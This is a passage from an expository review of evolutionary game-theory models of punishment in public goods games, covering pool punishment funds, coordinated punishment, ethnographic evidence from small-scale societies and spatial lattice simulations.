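The model also depends on voluntary participation, and Sigmund and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its range, as it did for peer punishment. The model further requires that pool punishers pay the fee only if someone else is willing to play. If they had to pay it regardless, a lone pool punisher among non-participants would earn 0.3 while the rest earned 1, and the chance of a takeover would drop from one half to zero. The model therefore fits a levy at the start of each joint venture better than a police force with permanent salaries.

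The fund has no manager either, so fees turn into fines automatically and nobody embezzles the money or takes bribes. Sigmund and colleagues say they do not specify how people set up the fund or "who guards the guardians". In the example, defecting becomes profitable in a population of pool punishers if about 40% of the fines go uncollected, so even moderate corruption could undo the result.

### Funds as a warning

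In the 2010 model, players ignore the fund when they decide whether to contribute. But a fund that exists before the game can also serve as a warning, much as a police station may deter crime. *Sanctions as honest signals* (Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues, 2014) added this effect by telling players, before they chose, whether their group had a fund.

This allows for opportunists, who never pay the fee and contribute only if there is a fund. The other values are the same as before, except that one pool punisher is enough to establish the fund and every defector pays a fixed fine of 1.5.

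A group consisting only of opportunists produces nothing. One pool punisher in the group makes all of them contribute, and each opportunist then earns 2 while the pool punisher earns 1.3. Opportunists do better than pool punishers within such a group, but they earn nothing when no pool punisher is present. If x is the share of opportunists in a large population of these two types, both earn the same on average when

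2(1 − x⁴) = 1.3.

The solution is x = 0.77. Opportunists do worse than pool punishers when their share is above this value, because too many of their groups have no fund, and better when it is below. The population therefore settles at 77% opportunists and 23% pool punishers. About 73% of groups have a fund, and everyone in those groups contributes.

The other three types cannot invade this mixture. Non-participants earn only 1, defectors pay fines, and cooperators contribute even in groups without a fund, where opportunists keep their money.

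The mixture can also emerge from a population of defectors when participation is compulsory. Without a fund, opportunists behave like defectors and earn the same, so their numbers can grow by drift. Once they exceed roughly 57% of the population, a lone pool punisher earns more than zero on average, because enough of the others cooperate in response to the fund. Pool punishers then spread until they reach their stable share. Schoenmakers and colleagues thus explain how pool punishment can arise and persist without second-order fines or the freedom to stay out.

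This result requires fairly strong selection. In the simulations with 100 players, the mixture determined the outcome when the selection strength s was above about 1. When s was 0.1 or less, the population kept changing from one strategy to another, and non-participants were the most common type.

Most people in the mixture still avoid the fee, partly because each additional pool punisher pays the full 0.7 for a fund that one person could have provided. Schoenmakers and colleagues therefore also let the pool punishers in a group split a total cost of 0.7, and separately added second-order fines.

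| Cost of the fund | Fines for not paying | Share who do not pay | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 each | No | 77% | 1.30 |
| 0.7 divided among those who pay | No | 65% | 1.65 |
| 0.7 each | Yes | 0% | 1.30 |
| 0.7 divided among those who pay | Yes | 0% | 1.86 |

Second-order fines alone make everyone pay but leave average income unchanged, because the additional fees exactly offset the gain from having a fund in every group. Sharing the cost removes most of the inefficiency that made the fund worse than peer punishment in the earlier model.

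The warning works only if enough players know about the fund. Opportunists who don't know about it defect and are fined. Opportunists and pool punishers can coexist only if at least 57% of players are informed, and about three quarters must be informed for the mixture to resist the other strategies. Everyone benefits from better information, including opportunists, who want to avoid fines. This gives people who pay for a fund a good reason to advertise it.

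Neither model lets people set up a fund that punishes contributors. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, added such funds and every possible response to them. When players could not see the funds, cooperation fell by about six percentage points compared with the original four strategies. Few players supported funds against contributors at any time, but those who did helped to displace cooperators. None of these funds fined people for failing to pay, so the comparison applies only to the weaker fund of 2010, not the strict one.

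When players could see the funds, there were 65 possible strategies, and the population again settled on a mixture of opportunists and a minority who paid to have defectors fined. In that mixture, a lone player who pays into a fund that punishes contributors earns at most 0.8, while everyone else earns 1.3. Visibility thus protects the fund from being turned against contributors, although García and Traulsen also assume that funds work as intended, without corruption.

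The rule that one person can establish an effective fund is harder to defend, especially in large groups. García and Traulsen found that cooperation survived when a fund needed two supporters. The share of players who paid into a fund rose from 23% to 43%, but the proportion of groups with a fund hardly changed.

A punishment fund is harder to start when one person's payment is too small to deter defectors. Schoenmakers and colleagues simulated groups of ten in which each pool punisher paid 0.3 to add 0.6 to the fine for defecting. One pool punisher cannot deter anyone, because a fine of 0.6 is less than the contribution of 1 that a defector saves. Opportunists contribute only if at least two others have paid into the fund, so a lone pool punisher among them loses both the fee and the contribution and gets nothing in return. A compulsory game can therefore end with either a mixture of opportunists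 and defectors or a cooperative mixture of opportunists and pool punishers, depending on how many pool punishers there are at the start. If people can stay out, the population reaches the cooperative mixture from any starting point.

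## Coordinated punishment

People who punish in person can limit their losses by first finding out how many others will join in, which a lone pool punisher cannot do. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, used this idea to explain how the first punishers could have spread, which the 2003 model of competing groups had not explained. They drew on ethnographic accounts in which people gossip about an offender and act only once most of the group agrees.

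### Signal first, punish later

In the model, groups of 18 form from a large population and stay together for 25 rounds on average. People inherit one of two strategies, punisher or non-punisher, and those with higher payoffs have more offspring. The first round has three stages.

1. Each punisher pays 1.5 to signal a willingness to punish.
2. Punishers who see at least τ other signals contribute to the public good. Otherwise they keep their money, as non-punishers do in any case.
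3. If there were enough signals, the punishers fine everyone who did not contribute. Each fine takes 1.5 from its target. With m punishers, it costs each of them 1.5/m².

All amounts are in units of one contribution (c = 1), and the synergy factor r is 2 or 4. The threshold τ is the number of other punishers required, so a threshold of three means that at least four punishers must be present.

Later rounds have no signalling. After a round of fines, non-punishers contribute to avoid being fined again. Each player still fails to contribute 10% of the time, either by mistake or because contributing is unusually costly at that moment. Punishers keep fining these lapses as long as at least τ others took part in the previous punishment.

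The term m² represents economies of scale. A lone punisher loses 1.5 by imposing a fine, while four punishers lose about 0.09 each, or 0.38 in total. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles justify this on the grounds that a heavily outnumbered target is unlikely to hurt anyone. That makes sense for a beating or a confrontation, but less so for work such as keeping watch, which takes the same total effort however many people share it.

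The table shows roughly what each punisher earns when r = 2 and the group has exactly as many punishers as the threshold requires.

| Punishers in the group | Cost to each per fine | First round | Each later round | All 25 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | −27.8 | −1.65 | −67 |
| 2 | 0.38 | −8.4 | +0.11 | −5.7 |
| 3 | 0.17 | −4.8 | +0.47 | +6.4 |
| 4 | 0.09 | −3.5 | +0.59 | +10.7 |
| 6 | 0.04 | −2.5 | +0.68 | +13.8 |
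| 11 | 0.01 | −1.5 | +0.73 | +15.9 |

Someone who punishes alone has to fine 17 people in the first round and then fine them again whenever they lapse, whereas someone who waits for three others to join loses only the 1.5 spent on the signal if they don't. Non-punishers earn nothing in a group with too few punishers.

### Why punishers and non-punishers coexist

Punishers do better than non-punishers only in groups that have exactly the required number. If the threshold is three, a person with three punishers among the 17 others gains 10.7 by being the fourth, because otherwise nobody in the group would cooperate. With fewer than three among the others, being a punisher loses 1.5. With four, the group would cooperate anyway, and a fifth punisher ends up 4.2 behind a non-punisher in the same position.

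Most punishers waste their signal when punishers are rare. When they are common, most groups have more than enough of them, and individuals do better by leaving the punishing to others. At intermediate frequencies, many groups have exactly the number they need, and punishers spread until the gains and losses balance. The next table gives approximate results for r = 2 when groups form at random.

| Threshold (τ) | Share of punishers needed before they can spread | Stable share of punishers | Groups with enough punishers | Average payoff over 25 rounds |
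|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Never spread | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 3 | 9% | 23% | 63% | 9.9 |
| 5 | 18% | 41% | 82% | 13.3 |
| 10 | 43% | 74% | 93% | 15.5 |

With a threshold of one, punishing has no net benefit for punishers, even in groups that just reach the threshold. Punishers do benefit in such groups when the threshold is two, but these groups are never common enough to offset the losses in other groups.

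Average payoffs rise because heavy punishment is confined to the first round. After that, non-punishers contribute too, and a group of 18 has about two lapses per round, which its punishers can handle at little loss to themselves. If everyone always contributed without signals or punishment, the average payoff would be 25. A threshold of three yields about two thirds of what the higher thresholds achieve, even though fewer than a quarter of the population punishes.

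In this mixture, punishers and non-punishers earn the same on average. Punishing therefore benefits the group without being altruistic, as long as groups form at random.

### How a few punishers get started

Signalling keeps punishers' losses small when coordination fails, but does not by itself allow rare punishers to spread. If 1% of a randomly mixed population are punishers, each has about a one in 1,600 chance of being grouped with at least three others. Punishers without three others in their group lose 1.5 each, so a population of non-punishers is stable at any threshold above zero.

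Boyd, Gintis and Bowles therefore added a modest tendency for individuals of the same type to be grouped together. They set relatedness within groups at 0.07, a rough estimate for hunter-gatherer bands and a little over half the value for first cousins. As a simple illustration, suppose each of the 17 others in a punisher's group has a 7% chance of also being a punisher, however rare punishers are in the whole population. The group then includes at least three other punishers about 11% of the time. When r = 4, each punisher gains about 55 from a group that reaches the threshold, so the expected gain is about 6, compared with an expected loss of 1.3 on wasted signals. When r = 2, each punisher gains only about 11 from such a group, and the expected gain falls just short of the expected loss.

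Similarly, in the full model with r = 4, rare punishers invade if the threshold is between one and three, and the population settles into a mixture in which most groups cooperate. They can't invade at higher thresholds, or at any threshold when r = 2. The title's claim that coordinated punishment "can proliferate when rare" thus depends on fairly productive cooperation and a low threshold. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles report that invasion is also possible in groups of 72, and at lower relatedness, if the benefits of cooperation are somewhat larger relative to its cost.

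Punishers with a high threshold cannot invade a population of punishers with a lower one, so the population does not evolve toward the higher average payoffs in the table. The model therefore predicts that only some members of a group will punish.

### What each assumption contributes

The option to hold back reduces a lone punisher's loss from about 67 to 1.5, so relatedness has to offset only the smaller loss.

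Without economies of scale, the total cost of a fine would be 1.5 no matter how many people imposed it. At r = 2, a group would then need six punishers instead of three for punishing to be profitable at the threshold. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles likewise found that punishers would have to be much more common before punishment could become stable.

Repetition matters because punishers always lose in the first round. In a group with exactly four punishers, each is 3.5 behind after one round and recovers 0.59 in each later round, so the group has to stay together for about six more rounds before they break even. The model therefore does not explain why the Zurich students punished strangers, except as a habit formed in longer-lasting groups.

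Relatedness makes rare punishers more likely to end up in the same group. It can also make punishment altruistic in the stable mixture of punishers and non-punishers, because part of the benefit goes to relatives.

Lehmann and colleagues had criticised earlier models for linking cooperation to punishment. That link is much weaker in Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's model, because punishers and non-punishers contribute under the same conditions after the first round. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles also showed that punishment can evolve without the link.

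### False signals and free-riders

A liar could signal, contribute in the first round to escape the fines, and leave the punishing to others. The liar avoids a fine of 1.5 but loses about 0.9 by contributing, even after getting back a share of the contribution. The net saving is about 0.6, less than half the cost of the signal.

A liar can also supply the last signal needed for a quorum. With a threshold of three, the first-round contributions of the three real punishers are worth only 0.3 to the liar. The punishers then notice that too few people took part and stop. Signals stay honest because sending one lowers the sender's payoff, and Boyd, Gintis and Bowles calculated the smallest reduction that keeps liars out.

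Ethnographers mostly describe signals that take little effort, such as gossip and grumbling, which would not meet this requirement. But people who live together learn from experience who keeps their word, whereas members of a newly formed group in the model know nothing about each other. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles regard this uncertainty as a worst case for punishment.

Second-order free-riders can enter the population without destroying cooperation. These free-riders contribute from the first round whenever enough others have signalled, but never signal or punish. They avoid the initial fines and so displace the ordinary non-punishers. They do not displace the punishers, because someone who stops punishing in a group with just enough punishers loses the benefits of cooperation. The share of punishers stays about the same, much as opportunists and pool punishers coexist when everyone can see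 a punishment fund.

### Do people punish this way outside the laboratory?

In *Reciprocity*, the philosopher Francesco Guala (2012) argues that punishment experiments have misled researchers because they do not reproduce what sustains cooperation in everyday life. He accepts that the experiments measure a real willingness to punish, but he found no evidence that small societies without rulers sustain economic cooperation through costly, uncoordinated punishment.

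He distinguishes the absolute cost of punishing, which is what punishers give up, from the relative cost, which is how much worse off they end up than group members who do not punish. If everyone shares equally in punishing, the relative cost is zero, and selection within the group does not work against punishers.

One of his main sources is a study by the anthropologist Polly Wiessner of 171 episodes of punishment among the Ju/'hoansi, hunter-gatherers in Botswana. Most of the punishment was verbal. Wiessner counted bad consequences for the punishers in 8% of cases, but these included damaged friendships and the loss of a member who left the group. Physical confrontation occurred in 2% of episodes and never caused serious injury. None of the cases that turned out badly for a punisher concerned sharing or economic free-riding.

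Guala also retells an episode that the anthropologist Colin Turnbull recorded among the Mbuti of central Africa. The Mbuti hunt by driving animals into a long arc of nets. A man named Cephu secretly moved his net in front of the others and caught the first animal. The other hunters mocked him, called a meeting and suggested that he leave if he thought himself too important for them. The few families with him could not hunt efficiently alone, so he apologised, and the others took all the meat from his camp. Later someone brought him food. The group lost almost nothing by punishing Cephu, because it outnumbered him and ate the meat it took.

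Larger communities often designed rules that removed the cost of punishing. Villages in Trentino, in northern Italy, used written charters to protect their common pastures from about 1200 until Napoleon abolished the charters. Guards who caught offenders kept a third of the fine, and people who reported offences also received a reward. The economist Marco Casari studied more than two hundred of these villages and found that the fines fell mostly on trespassers from outside.

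Guala cites the 2010 model to support his view that coordinated punishment has an advantage. He mainly objects to the idea that individuals each decide to punish at a loss to themselves. He also warns that such punishment can provoke revenge and feuds, which the rules of most experiments prevent.

### The reply

In a commentary published with the article, Bowles, Boyd, Mathew and Richerson agree that the more costly kinds of punishment are usually collective. They say their theory never required punishment to be uncoordinated or very costly. They call punishment costly whenever its cost, however small, exceeds the punisher's private benefit, because that is enough to create second-order free-riders.

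Much of the disagreement is therefore about definitions, but the commentary also describes cases in which punishing was dangerous. Among the Walbiri of Australia, the community decided whether someone had committed an offence, chose a person to punish the offender, and appointed others to protect the punisher from retaliation. Among the Aranda, elders sent groups of young men to execute wrongdoers. In two cases, relatives of the executed person considered the execution unjustified and killed the young men.

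These cases show that groups can coordinate punishment without the equal cost sharing that the 2010 model assumes. The elders made the decision, and the young men took the risk. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015) reports a similar result from a laboratory experiment, in which group members tacitly left the punishing to whoever could do it most effectively, even when that person lost money by it.

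Bowles and his co-authors also argue that the experiments are a guide to behaviour outside them. Brazilian shrimpers who contributed more in a public goods game cut larger holes in their traps, which let young shrimp escape and preserved the stock for everyone. Among 49 groups of Ethiopian herders who managed forests together, groups in which more members matched others' contributions in an experiment planted more trees. Both results concern willingness to cooperate, so they provide little evidence about how people punish.

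Guala had used Casari's work on the charters. In a separate reply, Casari wrote that punishment may be rare because people have better options, such as gossiping, moving camp or setting up an institution. The threat of punishment may still matter even if people rarely carry it out. He added that costly punishment continues in Trentino, where two people had recently cut down 1,800 young grapevines in one night, the latest of several such attacks. But the culprits generally remain unknown, which makes it hard to tell punishment from spite.

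### Cowards and deserters among the Turkana

The most detailed evidence for costly collective punishment comes from the Turkana, nomadic herders in Kenya who have no central government and raid neighbouring peoples for cattle. Sarah Mathew studied them for nine and a half months between 2008 and 2010. According to the study's *Supporting Information*, local assistants recruited nomadic men visiting a town near the ethnic border and left out the town's settled Turkana, many of whom had gone to school or given up herding.

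Mathew and Boyd (2011), in *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, reconstructed 88 recent raids from participants' accounts. Raiding parties had several hundred warriors, most of whom were neither relatives nor day-to-day associates. Each risked his life for benefits that others shared. Some men deserted on the way or held back in the fighting, and the community punished such men with collective beatings and fines.

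As in the 2010 model, people agree before they act. Community members first discuss whether the man did wrong. If they decide that he did, men of his own age group, rather than those his cowardice endangered, beat him. Bowles and his co-authors note that this takes time and effort and can damage valuable friendships. The study shows that a society without police can organise costly punishment of free-riders. However, it relies on what men remembered and chose to tell, and cannot show how many would have fought without the threat of a beating.

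The size of the raids is a problem for the model. In a group of 18, one more punisher can decide whether everyone cooperates. Among 300 warriors, one man who hangs back hardly affects the chance of victory, and anyone who punishes him gets only a tiny share of the benefit. Boyd and Richerson (2022), in *Large-scale cooperation in small-scale foraging societies*, acknowledge that coordination eases the free-rider problem but that models of it still produce cooperation only in groups up to about the size of a band.

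Boyd and Richerson argue that hunter-gatherers regularly cooperated in large groups. In 1771 a traveller saw between 350 and 600 people hunting caribou near the Coppermine River in northern Canada. At a site in Colorado, hunters drove about 200 bison into a ravine 8,500 years ago, and the amount of meat they butchered suggests that about 150 people took part. Boyd and Richerson chose these examples because the groups were large, so they show that such cooperation occurred but not how common it was. The examples also don't show whether the cooperation depended on punishment.

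Social pressure on punishers may help in larger groups. Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, presented Turkana participants with short stories about people who failed to punish an offender or punished irresponsibly. The participants wanted both to be punished. This is evidence for second-order punishment, which Sigmund had not found in the experiments up to 2007. However, the study measured how people felt about imaginary cases, and disapproval may not always lead to action.

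### A survey of sixty societies

Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues (2026), in *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, looked for punishment in ethnographic writing on 60 largely non-industrial societies. At least two coders read each of 3,961 passages and distinguished victims who retaliated from third parties who punished on behalf of relatives, friends or the wider community.

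Third-party punishment appeared in about 94% of the societies and retaliation by victims in about 67%. Most third-party punishment was on behalf of the community, and was typically collective and approved by it. Among the Copper Inuit of the Arctic, for example, the group chose an avenger after a killing. In preliminary coding of 1,176 passages on community punishment, 38% described punishment by formal institutions, 27% described informal punishment, and the rest were unclear or mixed.

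The survey weakens the claim that third-party punishment is rare in small societies, but it supports Guala's view that individuals seldom impose it on their own initiative. Societies with more specialised roles and more political integration had somewhat more punishment on behalf of the community and less retaliation by victims.

Garfield and colleagues counted anything that left an offender worse off as punishment, including ridicule, which Guala would say puts little burden on the punisher. They found the passages by searching for topics such as offences and sanctions, so the figures do not measure how often people punished in daily life. The passages cover murder, incest and adultery as well as failures to contribute, and they seldom mention what the punishers lost.

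## Punishment funds on a lattice

Peer punishers on a lattice can survive against cooperators because the two end up in separate territories. This separation helps pool punishers less, because they pay the fund's fee even deep inside their own territory, so a cooperator who appears there earns more than they do.

### Fees everywhere, fines nearby

Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc (2011), in *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool punishment*, added a fund to the square lattice of the peer punishment studies, with the same groups of five and the same copying rule (K = 0.5). In a group with k contributors, who each put in 1, the payoffs are

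- cooperator: rk/5 − 1
- pool punisher: rk/5 − 1 − G
- defector: rk/5 − B if the group contains a pool punisher, and rk/5 if it does not

A single pool punisher in a group triggers the full fine, and more punishers do not increase it. Each pool punisher belongs to five groups and pays 5G in total across them. Everyone has to take part, and nobody fines cooperators.

At r = 2, defectors win if there is no punishment. With a fee of 0.01, the outcome changed three times as the fine rose from 0.6 to 0.7.

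1. At the lowest fines, only defectors survived.
2. Pool punishers then held out among the defectors in compact clusters. Cooperators died out because r was too low for them.
3. At a slightly higher fine, pool punishers took over the whole lattice.
4. Above that, all three strategies persisted, and they continued to do so however high the fine.

The last outcome is cyclic dominance. Cooperators spread among pool punishers because they don't pay the fee, defectors spread among cooperators because cooperators don't fine them, and pool punishers spread among defectors because the fines reduce defectors' payoffs. With a fee of 0.01, a cooperator surrounded by pool punishers earns only 0.05 more than they do, so a neighbour that compares payoffs with it copies it 52.5% of the time. Cooperators therefore advance very slowly, and their borders with the pool punishers are ragged.

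When the fee is higher, pool punishers need a higher fine to beat defectors. At the boundary between the parameter values where defectors win and those where pool punishers win, an increase of 0.1 in the fine offsets an increase of about 0.08 in the fee. The ratio follows from the geometry of the front where the two strategies meet on the lattice. A pool punisher on the front pays the fee in all five of its groups, while the defector opposite pays the fine in only four, because its fifth group contains only defectors.

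### Why a higher fine can leave fewer punishers

Once the cycle has begun, raising the fine further reduces the share of pool punishers. A simplified calculation that ignores the lattice shows why. Let a be the rate at which pool punishers replace defectors when they meet, b the rate at which cooperators replace pool punishers, and d the rate at which defectors replace cooperators. The three shares balance when

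- pool punishers = d/(a + b + d)
- cooperators = a/(a + b + d)
- defectors = b/(a + b + d)

If the three strategies replace one another in a cycle at equal rates, each has a third of the population. A higher fine increases a, the rate at which pool punishers replace defectors. If a doubles, cooperators rise to a half, while pool punishers and defectors both fall to a quarter. Pool punishers remove more of the defectors that limit cooperators, and the cooperators then replace pool punishers. Szolnoki and colleagues found that a higher fee can likewise increase the share of pool punishers, because it makes them less effective against defectors, so fewer cooperators survive to replace them.

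Average income is higher in the cycle than under universal defection but lower than on a lattice of pool punishers. With r = 2, a fee of 0.1, a fine of 0.79 and a third of the lattice for each strategy, average income per group is at least 0.37, even if every defector pays the fine in every group. It would be 0.9 if everyone were a pool punisher and 0 if everyone defected.

At r = 3.5, still too low for cooperators to survive without punishment, raising the fine can sharply change the outcome. With a fee of 0.4, pool punishers came close to filling the lattice as the fine rose. Over the next range of fines, up to 1.30, chance decided the outcome. Pool punishers won if cooperators died out first, and defectors won if pool punishers died out first. Just above 1.30, all three strategies survived, but defectors held nearly the whole lattice. Islands of pool punishers grew among the defectors,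 while islands of cooperators shrank. Cooperators lasted only because some of them met a growing island of pool punishers and took it over, after which defectors broke it up.

At the same fee, fines between 0.607 and 0.660 also produced a cycle in which cooperators invaded a mixture of defectors and pool punishers, defectors replaced the cooperators, and the mixture then spread among the defectors.

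At r = 3.8, cooperators survive without punishment, though defectors outnumber them by roughly two to one. A small fine changes nothing, but above a threshold, pool punishers suddenly replace the cooperators, as peer punishers did, by taking more territory from the defectors. Szolnoki and Perc (2013) argue in *Effectiveness of conditional punishment for the evolution of public cooperation* that such indirect contests often let seemingly inferior strategies survive on a lattice. In their example, some peer punishers scaled both the fine and the cost of imposing it to the number of other punishers present, and they displaced cooperators at lower fines than ordinary peer punishers could.

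With a fund, however, cooperators return when fines rise still higher. At a fee of 0.1, the cooperators eventually drove out the pool punishers, and the lattice went back to its state without punishment. A fund at r = 3.8 therefore suppresses defectors best at an intermediate fine, whereas a high enough peer fine always eliminates them.

### When the lattice is too small

Some of these outcomes appear only on very large lattices. With r = 2, a fee of 0.1 and a fine of 0.79, a lattice with 390 players on each side (about 152,000 in all) started from a random state and ended with only pool punishers. The cycle emerged reliably from a random start only when each side had more than 1,500 players (more than 2.25 million in all).

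On the small lattice, defectors wipe out the cooperators early, before the pool punishers have spread enough to protect them. On a large one, a few cooperators survive and later spread. To check this, Szolnoki and colleagues started the small lattice with large blocks of each strategy instead of a random mixture, and the cycle appeared. They then placed the cycle next to an area of pool punishers, and the cycle took over.

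Physicists treat the small-lattice result as an error because they want to know the outcome in an unlimited population. Real communities that run their own funds usually have far fewer than 152,000 members, so an early extinction of cooperators is a realistic possibility. But that extinction would not protect these communities for long if people occasionally tried new strategies. In a lattice of pool punishers, a single cooperator has about a 63% chance of eventually taking over when the fee is 0.1, and almost a 10% chance even when it is 0.01. Defectors could then displace the cooperators.

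As with peer punishers, a random start does not show whether pool punishers can spread when they are rare. On a lattice with r = 2, a fee of 0.01 and a fine of 2, a lone pool punisher among defectors has a total payoff of −3.05 from its five groups. Each adjacent defector shares two of those groups, pays two fines and has a total payoff of −3.2, so pool punishment tends to spread. In a large well-mixed population, by contrast, a lone pool punisher competes mostly with defectors who never meet it and so pay no fines.

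*Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* reached a similar conclusion by calculation. In structured populations, a sufficiently high fine makes universal defection unstable and leads to the three-strategy cycle, whereas in well-mixed populations defection remains stable at any fine. But structure is a disadvantage at low fines, and pool punishment needs a slightly higher fine to have any effect than in well-mixed populations.

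### A fund that has to balance its books

The 2011 fund imposes fines no matter how little money comes in. In *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012), Matjaž Perc examined whether the fees would cover the cost of punishment. The fund in his model operates across the whole lattice, so every defector pays the fine and every pool punisher pays the fee, whoever their neighbours are. Cooperators pay a fraction δ of the fine because they withhold only the fee.

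Perc states fees and fines as totals over a player's five groups, so a fee of 1 corresponds to 0.2 per group in the earlier study. If G and B stand for these totals, the fund's balance per player is

G × (share of pool punishers) − B × (share of defectors + δ × share of cooperators).

Pool punishers displaced cooperators when the share of the fine B that cooperators paid (δB) exceeded the punishers' fee (G). With a fee of 1, the threshold was a fine of 1 if cooperators paid the full fine (δ = 1) and 2 if they paid half (δ = 0.5). At r = 4 and δ = 0.5, cooperators eliminated the pool punishers at a fine of 1.99, and pool punishers eliminated the cooperators at 2.01. The two runs looked the same for the first 100 rounds and took about 10,000 to settle because the two strategies' payoffs differed by only 0.005.

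Perc concludes that spatial structure can solve the second-order problem for a fund. But the boundary δB = G comes from setting the payoffs of pool punishers and cooperators equal, and a well-mixed calculation gives the same result. A pool punisher pays G and a cooperator pays a fine of δB wherever they are on the lattice, so neither gains by moving away from the other. The fine on cooperators therefore determines which strategy wins, and the lattice has no effect.

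The lattice helps contributors against defectors. With a fee of 1 and a fine of 2, a pool punisher gives up 5 in contributions and 1 in fees, while a defector loses 2. Relative to a defector, a pool punisher therefore gives up a net 4 instead of 5, or 20% less. In a well-mixed population, pool punishers then do better than defectors only if r exceeds 4. On the lattice, the minimum r at which contributors survive falls by the same 20%, from 3.74 to about 3.

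In Perc's simulations, the fund was solvent only if cooperators had died out. Perc infers that cooperators harm a fund more than defectors do, because the balance could stay positive with up to half the lattice defecting, but not with even a tiny fraction of cooperators. This comparison is misleading because cooperators and pool punishers never coexist in the model in the long run, so any lattice that still has cooperators has no one left to pay the fee. The result does not show that a fund would go bankrupt because a few people skipped the fee.

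The figure of one half is also a best case. If the fee is 1, the fine is B and there are no cooperators, the balance is positive only while the share of defectors is below 1/(1 + B). This threshold is a half at a fine of 1, a third at a fine of 2 and a fifth at a fine of 4.

The fund in Perc's model spends as much on each fine as the offender loses, and it keeps none of the money. This is stricter than the arrangement in many real funds, which collect the fines they impose. The guards in Trentino, for example, took part of their pay from fines. But the model is lenient in letting an empty fund go on fining people. When δ = 0.5 and the fine is below 2, no pool punishers remain, yet defectors still pay twice as much as cooperators, so cooperation survives at lower values of r. Perc suggests that lobbying or loans might keep a fund going through a deficit, but this could hardly last if nobody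 paid into it.

### Does a fund need to fine cooperators?

The two studies seem to disagree. Szolnoki and colleagues say that pool punishment on a lattice can generally survive without fines on cooperators, while Perc finds that it cannot be sustained without those fines.

Part of the explanation is where the fines fall. In the 2011 model, fines protect only players near a pool punisher, so pool punishers can gain ground against defectors where cooperators cannot. In Perc's model, the fund protects all contributors equally. If cooperators paid no fine in that model, they would earn more than pool punishers everywhere and always replace them.

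The studies also set different standards, since pool punishers survive in the 2011 cycle even though their fund would probably fail Perc's test of solvency. With a fee of 0.1 and a fine of 0.79, one fine uses up nearly eight fees, and the cycle always contains many defectors. The 2011 result therefore shows that pool punishers can survive without fining cooperators, provided that punishment is local and the fund can impose fines worth far more than it takes in.

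Other work suggests that pool punishers do not always survive even then. Ohdaira (2022), in *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff*, simulated 1,000 players on a one-dimensional lattice, with r = 3, a fee of 0.3 and a fine of 1. Under ordinary pool punishment, cooperators who paid no fee took over almost the whole population. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (2021) likewise found that network structure can hinder the evolution of punishing institutions.

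### Peer punishers against the fund

In *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games*, Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó (2011) put peer punishers, pool punishers, cooperators and defectors on the same lattice. The fund worked as in the other 2011 study, without fines on cooperators or peer punishers. They compared two strengths of peer punishment.

In the "hard" version, a peer punisher paid as much to fine one defector as a pool punisher paid for the fund (γ = G), and each peer fine was as large as the fund's (β = B). Pool punishers died out at every value of r. Peer punishers paid more when surrounded by defectors, but their fines added up, and they paid nothing once the defectors were gone.

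When peer punishment was costly (γ = 0.8) and r = 2, a block of punishers could push back defectors once the fine exceeded about 1.0, but defectors still won at fines up to 1.48, and punishers needed a fine above 2.10 to take over completely. Along the border, fining reduced the payoffs of both punishers and defectors so much that cooperators did better than either. The cooperators formed a layer one player thick between the two groups, and where they accumulated, defectors broke through them into the punishers' territory.

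In the "weak" version, γ was a quarter of the fund's fee and β a quarter of its fine, so a peer punisher paid as much as a pool punisher only if all four others in the group defected. Pool punishers survived only in this version, even though it might seem to favour peer punishers even more.

At r = 3.8 and a fee of 0.005, the survivors changed repeatedly as the fine increased:

| Level of fine | Survivors |
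|---|---|
| Lowest | Defectors and cooperators |
| Slightly higher | Defectors and peer punishers |
| Low to moderate | Defectors and pool punishers |
| Moderate | Defectors and both kinds of punisher |
| Higher | Defectors and peer punishers |
| Highest | Peer punishers |

In the third row, pool punishers displaced both cooperators and peer punishers, though neither of those groups pays the fee. This is probably partly because a single pool punisher triggers the full fine, while a single peer punisher imposes only a quarter of it. At these fines, the two kinds of punisher live in separate clusters among the defectors. As fines rise, the clusters grow and merge, and peer punishers win when the two kinds meet directly because they pay less. If the fee exceeded about 0.025, pool punishers died out at every fine.

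At r = 2, pool and peer punishment could cancel each other out. With a fee of 0.1 and fines just below 0.98, a large enough block of pool punishers could defeat defectors. But the descendants of a single cooperator or peer punisher could take over that block, and defectors then displaced them. Only defectors survived, although either the fund or a slightly higher peer fine would have sustained cooperation by itself.

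Adding a fourth strategy also made the problem of lattice size worse. With r = 2, a fee of 0.1 and a fine of 0.78, even lattices of 25 million players usually ended with only defectors or only pool punishers. A few runs reached a cycle of defectors, cooperators and pool punishers. Szolnoki and colleagues tested this cycle against the other outcomes and found it the most stable.

### Specialists who live on taxes

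A community can also pay specialists to punish, as it pays a police force. *Mercenary punishment in structured populations* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2021) models specialists who share in the public good but do not contribute to it. Each specialist pays a fixed cost G per group, like the fee for a fund, and imposes a fine of B on every defector in the group. Everyone, including defectors, pays a tax T, which the specialists in the group divide among themselves.

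An earlier well-mixed version of the model, without the tax, ended with only defectors. On the lattice, specialists could survive without the tax because they lived on cooperators' contributions. With r = 3 and a fine of 0.4, the result depended on the cost of being a specialist. At low cost, specialists took over and nobody contributed. At intermediate costs, they coexisted with cooperators, without defectors. At higher costs, for example 0.5, the population entered a cycle in which cooperators displaced specialists, specialists displaced defectors and defectors displaced cooperators. At very high costs, defectors won.

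Average income was highest when policing was fairly expensive. At r = 3, a contributor takes a net loss of 0.4 per group. If policing costs much less than this, people have little reason to contribute, and the population ends up with too many police and no contributions for them to protect.

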